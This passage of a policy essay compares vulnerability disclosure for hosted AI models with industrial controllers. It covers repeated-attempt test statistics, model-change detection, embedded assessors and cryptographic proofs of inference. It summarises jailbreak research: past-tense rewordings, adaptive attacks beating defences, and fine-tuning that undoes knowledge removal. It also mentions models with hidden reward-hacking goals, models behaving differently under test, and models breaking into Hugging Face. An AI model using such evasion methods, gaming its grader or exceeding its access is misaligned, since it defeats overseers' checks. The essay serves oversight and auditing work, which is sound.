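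In the Medicare case, a conventional advisory would not have reached Services Australia. The agency hadn't bought anything from OpenAI, so it wasn't on any customer list and had no reason to read OpenAI's notices. An AI company whose agents act on the open internet therefore needs a way to contact the owner of almost any website, and someone on duty who can tell an urgent incident from a routine tip.

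Large services fix bugs all the time, and customers who receive hundreds of notices will probably ignore the important ones. This is a good reason not to publish a repaired bug that exposed no data and couldn't affect anyone else's product. It doesn't justify silence about EchoLeak or the redis-py bug, because other people had something to check in those cases.

### Component lists for AI services

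A company can't warn the right people about a faulty component if nobody knows who uses it. None of the AI companies in these cases appears to publish a machine-readable list of the software behind its hosted models. The public learned from a failure in the redis-py library that ChatGPT relied on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for them. These lists are useful when a supplier has a breach. In late 2025, attackers stole data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI said the incident was confined to Mixpanel's systems, and that it had also notified a limited number of ChatGPT users, such as people who had contacted its help centre. But a list of subprocessors only names companies, so it wouldn't tell a customer which version of vLLM or redis-py a service runs.

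When AI companies distribute software, users have to install the fixes. In April 2026, a compromised third-party development tool, Axios, affected OpenAI's Mac apps. OECD's *OpenAI Issues Urgent Security Update for Mac Apps After Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no breach of user data but urged people to update because of the risk of counterfeit apps. In this case, OpenAI was in the same position as a controller maker, and anyone could inspect the installed app for its components.

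Formats for an AI bill of materials already exist. CycloneDX, a standard for component lists, added machine learning models in 2023, and its main alternative, SPDX, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. Besides ordinary libraries, these lists can name the model, its training data, and its known limitations. In 2025, a G7 working group led by the German and Italian cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for the lists. It was meant to start a discussion and didn't require developers to produce them.

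European law goes somewhat further. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of covered products to keep a software bill of materials. They won't have to publish it, and it need only include top-level components, so code buried as deeply as Treck's could still be missing. Most closed models available only over the internet will probably fall outside the requirement.

The EU AI Act does apply to such models. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give documentation to companies that build on their models. That documentation includes the versions of software needed to use the model, but it isn't a full inventory of the developer's servers.

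A complete public list would help attackers choose which services to try whenever someone announced a flaw in a library. It could also be hard to keep current, because a large AI service may change its components many times a day. Developers could reduce the risk of attack by sharing the list confidentially with business customers, or by keeping it private and publishing a "not affected" statement when a serious flaw appears. Customers would have to take that statement on trust.

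Even a perfect list of components would have helped in only some of these cases. AI companies' customers would have known to ask about redis-py, vLLM or LiteLLM. The list wouldn't have revealed EchoLeak, which came from how Copilot handled an email, or the weakness that Carlini and colleagues found in the query interfaces. A list of Claude's components wouldn't normally include Anthropic's HR software. For LiteLLM, the list would also have had to record which exact versions were installed and when, because the poisoned packages were available for three hours at most.

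## Tests of what outsiders can establish without inspecting a model

A researcher with an ordinary account can show that a closed model has a flaw, and can often tell when the model has changed. She usually can't find the cause, tell who was affected, or confirm that a fix still works when an attacker rewords the prompt. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a few outside assessors more access, but both companies can redact what those assessors publish.

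### Firmware and query access

The researcher in the water company example can copy her controller's firmware from its memory chip or download it from the maker's website. A disassembler turns the machine code into instructions that an engineer can read. When the maker releases an update, she can run a program that matches the functions in the old and new versions and lists the ones that differ. If the flaw was a missing length check, the list should include a function that now has one. The work is slow, and some makers encrypt their firmware, but the maker can't take away her copy of the old version.

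The owner of a hosted model decides what a query costs, how many requests an account may send, which settings the user can change, and what will get the account closed. The owner can also replace the model between two requests without telling anyone.

Outsiders who can't inspect a model have trouble finding the cause of a flaw. If the model gives a forbidden answer, its training may have gone wrong or a filter may have missed the request, and the reply looks the same in both cases. The owner of an industrial controller can test whether a flaw affects her own unit, while customers of an AI service depend on the company's logs to find out.

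Dating a flaw is difficult even in industrial controllers. Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers can find the exact change that introduced a flaw in open-source software, but generally not in proprietary industrial products. A controller's owner can still install old firmware and try the attack on it. Plants often have old versions available, since one that stays three releases behind on Siemens' S7-1500 controllers may be a year out of date. Outsiders can't test an AI model after the company retires it.

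Thomas and colleagues use the Triton malware to show why the date matters. Triton was discovered because a plant's safety systems kept shutting down unexpectedly and the owner investigated. An owner who knows when a flaw existed can re-examine unexplained events from that period. If an AI company published the dates when its service had flaws, customers could re-examine their assistant's odd behaviour in the same way.

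### How many attempts a test needs

Learned weaknesses often appear only some of the time, so a tester has to repeat the request. If a flaw appears with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* attempts reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears 2% of the time. An engineer at the AI company who tries the prompt ten times has an 82% chance of missing the flaw, and might close a valid report.

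After a claimed repair, the tester wants to know how high the failure rate could still be if every attempt comes back clean. With 1,000 clean attempts, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

which is about 0.3%. If users sent that prompt a million times, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures. Pushing the limit down to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean attempts, which an ordinary account may not allow.

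Old conversations are weak evidence of when a flaw first appeared. Suppose a customer sent the same prompt 20 times last spring and saved the answers, all of them harmless. If the flaw already existed and caused a harmful answer 2% of the time, the chance of getting 20 harmless answers was 67%.

These figures assume that the tester is dealing with one unchanging system. Large services often introduce a new version gradually. If one request in ten still goes to the old model, a flaw that appeared in 2% of attempts before the repair now appears in only 0.2%, and a tester who makes 149 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing nothing and concluding that the repair is complete. The attempts would also no longer be independent if the company reused stored answers to identical prompts or flagged the tester's account after the first few tries.

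### Repairs and new wordings

A thousand clean attempts also don't show how the model would respond to prompts the tester didn't try. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reworded harmful requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always refused as questions about how people did these things in the past. Direct requests succeeded 1% of the time, but 88% succeeded with up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each. Extra tries explain some of the increase, but 20 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success only about 18% of the time, so most of the increase came from the wording.

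Specially built defences have also failed against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hostile instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used automated search and human testers to design attacks for each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A commercial service can slow this kind of search by closing accounts that send thousands of hostile prompts, but attackers can open new accounts.

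A controller patch can fail in the same way. But the controller's owner can read the patched code to see whether the cause is still there, whereas the user of a closed model can only keep trying new wordings.

It would therefore be more honest to describe many AI repairs by how much harder they make the attack. If a repair cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.1% per attempt, an attacker needs about 20 times as many tries, which may deter most people. But someone willing to make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of success, so an advisory that called the flaw "fixed" would mislead customers about the risk from persistent attackers.

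### Detecting a changed model

A tester who has made her 1,000 attempts needs to know whether the model is still the one she tested. Most research on this concerns companies that resell access to a well-known model and might save money by quietly using a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2025) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, and 11 of the services gave measurably different answers.

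*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and many from a genuine copy of the model on her own machine, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If it keeps landing near the top or bottom over many prompts, something is different. The prompts can look like normal use, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

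An honest provider can fail a test for model substitution because a different randomness setting or a hidden system instruction also changes the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes these changes from substitution by looking at individual answers. A changed setting shifts the whole batch slightly, while a provider that sends some requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that the claimed model would rarely produce. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and limited false alarms across a range of honest providers.

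These methods need a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and for a closed model only the developer has one. An outsider can still compare the service's current answers with its past ones. *You've Changed* (2025) tested this on OpenAI models by having each one write 2,000 fictional reviews and comparing linguistic features of the text. The study simulated an update partway through monitoring by replacing part of one model's reviews with another's.

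A cheaper approach looks for prompts on which the model is almost undecided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) calls them border inputs. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why they are so sensitive. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the first has a score that is *d* higher than the second, and the randomness setting (the temperature) is *T*. The probability of the first token is

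1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

With *T* = 0.1 and *d* = 0, each of the two tokens comes up half the time. If an update raises *d* to 0.1, the first token comes up 73% of the time, and a few dozen short requests will probably reveal the change. On an ordinary prompt with *d* = 5, the same update has no visible effect. On a benchmark of small changes to models, the method performed about as well as tests that use more than the output text, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only test.

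Companies have ways to hide changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised model, mix answers from two models at random, or limit the information they return. Honest companies are also hard to test because they change settings and infrastructure all the time. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

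In a disclosure, these tests are most useful for showing that earlier results are out of date. If they detect a change in the model the week after the finder confirmed a repair, she knows to check the repair again. Volunteers could also run the tests continuously and publish a dated list of changes to each closed model, independently of the companies. The list could narrow down when a flaw appeared but not confirm it, because it wouldn't show whether a change was a security repair, a cost saving or a new filter.

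### What access to the weights adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a model isn't enough to audit it. With the weights, auditors can search for attacks more efficiently, study the model's internal workings, and retrain it to bring out abilities it normally hides. The paper also calls for giving auditors access to training data and internal documents. Its case rested largely on what such techniques could do, and experiments have since tested parts of it.

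For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because that team also lacked the training data, its failure can't be attributed to the missing weights alone, and a single team may have been unlucky. But the result fits the experience with controllers, where researchers usually find the cause of a flaw by taking the product apart.

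Access to a model's weights also helps in checking repairs. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and found that 16 steps of further training could undo the best removal methods. The repairs had left the knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach. Someone limited to queries could have seen only clean answers from such a model and concluded that the repair had worked. Tampering attacks of this kind also helped predict how well new prompts would work against the same model.

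Outsiders may miss some risks even if they have the finished weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring, or on a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but it is right that an outsider who receives a finished model can't see how the company monitors it.

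### Assessors inside the companies

Closed weights normally stay with the developer, so some assessors now go to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can redact them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

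METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

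The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. So the public knows that METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, but can't check most of METR's reasoning.

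On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access and publication terms differ.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the staff can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that it declined.

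Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter, six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that the lab's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

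METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It can test versions of the model saved at different points during the run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so outsiders will probably learn the least from its work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms support this argument, at least for Transluce. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

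None of these assessors has the job of handling flaw reports from the public. But someone trying to work out when a flaw first appeared would need the kind of access METR has to saved versions, and an assessor with access to logs could check a company's claim that nobody had exploited the flaw. If a company rejected a researcher's report, an assessor could run her prompt on the version she had used and publish only the success rate. The company would have to agree to such checks in advance, because an assessor who needs its permission for each one can't settle a researcher's dispute with it.

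### Proving which model answered

Cryptography could answer a narrower question, which model produced a given reply, without giving outsiders access to the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for doing this. The company first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. Each reply can then come with a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced it, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

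Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Making a proof took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only previous system to produce proofs for Maverick needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

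Proofs take too much GPU time to use on all of a service's traffic, since proving even 1% of replies would raise its GPU use by 70% to 95%. But a disclosure would only need proofs for the 1,000 attempts in a repair test. Those would take about as much GPU time as 70,000 to 95,000 ordinary replies, which a large AI company could easily supply, and the researcher could check all the proofs in under five hours.

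An outsider would have to choose which replies the company must prove came from the published model, and only after those replies had arrived. If the company knew the choice in advance, it could use the published model for those replies and a different one for the rest.

A proof also covers only the weights. Adding a filter to fix a jailbreak leaves the fingerprint unchanged, while retraining the model for an unrelated reason changes it. A model with a serious flaw produces proofs just as valid as a safe model's. Anthropic describes the work as intermediate progress.

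| Disclosure step | What an embedded assessor could do | What provable inference could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the report | Run the prompt on the version the finder used | Tie the finder's saved answer to particular weights |
| Find the cause | Examine training records and internal workings, if the company grants access | Nothing |
| Judge whom it affected | Check the company's search of its logs | Let customers identify the weights behind their own answers, if they kept the proofs |
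| Date the flaw | Test older saved versions | Show which weights produced a bad answer on a known date |
| Check the repair | Try new wordings on the old and new versions | Confirm that the tests ran on the new weights |
| Publish the result | Publish what the company doesn't redact | Give anyone a proof to check |

### What the law allows researchers to do

US copyright law generally forbids breaking the technical locks that protect software, which could include the encryption on a controller's firmware. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and in October 2024 it renewed one for good-faith security research. The exemption covers a device the researcher lawfully acquired, so the researcher with the second-hand controller doesn't need the maker's permission. It also covers other people's computers if the owner or operator authorises the work. It doesn't protect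 researchers from liability under other laws.

An AI company's servers fall under the second part, so the researcher needs permission. In the same 2024 proceeding, AI researchers asked for a separate exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative models. The Copyright Office recommended against it. It recognised the research's importance but found that the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

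This finding was reasonable, because typing an unusual prompt doesn't bypass an access control. The more immediate risk is that the company closes the researcher's account. Terms of service commonly ban reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak has usually made such an attempt. Closing her account can cut off her only access to the flaw, so she can't check the fix. A controller maker that dislikes a report can't do this, because the researcher still has the controller.

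Outsiders who test closed models also face some uncertainty under computer crime law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and courts have disagreed for years about what counts as unauthorised. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that research on bias or harmful advice counts as security research.

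Companies can remove much of this risk themselves with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Many disclosure policies include one, but it usually covers only research within the policy's scope, so a company that excludes jailbreaks may leave the people who study them unprotected. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith research. The promise about accounts matters more in practice. Companies worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, so the paper suggests that independent bodies could approve researchers in advance or review account closures afterward.

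### Why companies refuse access, and the replies

Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It says it redacted METR's report because the evidence could speed up other AI developers. These are stronger arguments than a controller maker could offer for hiding its firmware. Copied firmware is of limited use without the hardware, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model.

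In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) replies that the research field is too young to rely on private judgement. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply confirm. If only a few assessors see the evidence, other researchers can't find mistakes in it or develop better standards.

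This objection is strongest for the broad risks that Cotra has in mind. An assessor who reports that a particular prompt succeeded 40 times in 2,000 attempts on a named version gives the public useful information, even if the model stays secret. But if a learned weakness takes hundreds of different wordings to measure, the choice of wordings affects the result, so readers would need to see how the assessor chose them. Commenting on METR's access, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

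The companies' reasons for secrecy also don't apply to most of what an advisory needs. A rival can't train a better model from the dates of a flaw, the versions it affected, the number of exposed accounts, or a description of how the company searched its logs. The prompt that triggers the flaw could help attackers, but the industrial process already keeps such details under embargo.

A company could also help researchers without giving away its weights by keeping the reported version available to the finder, through the company's own interface, until both sides agree on the repair. The finder could then run the same prompts on the old and new versions. Old models take up expensive hardware, so the company might reasonably set a time limit, such as the length of the embargo.
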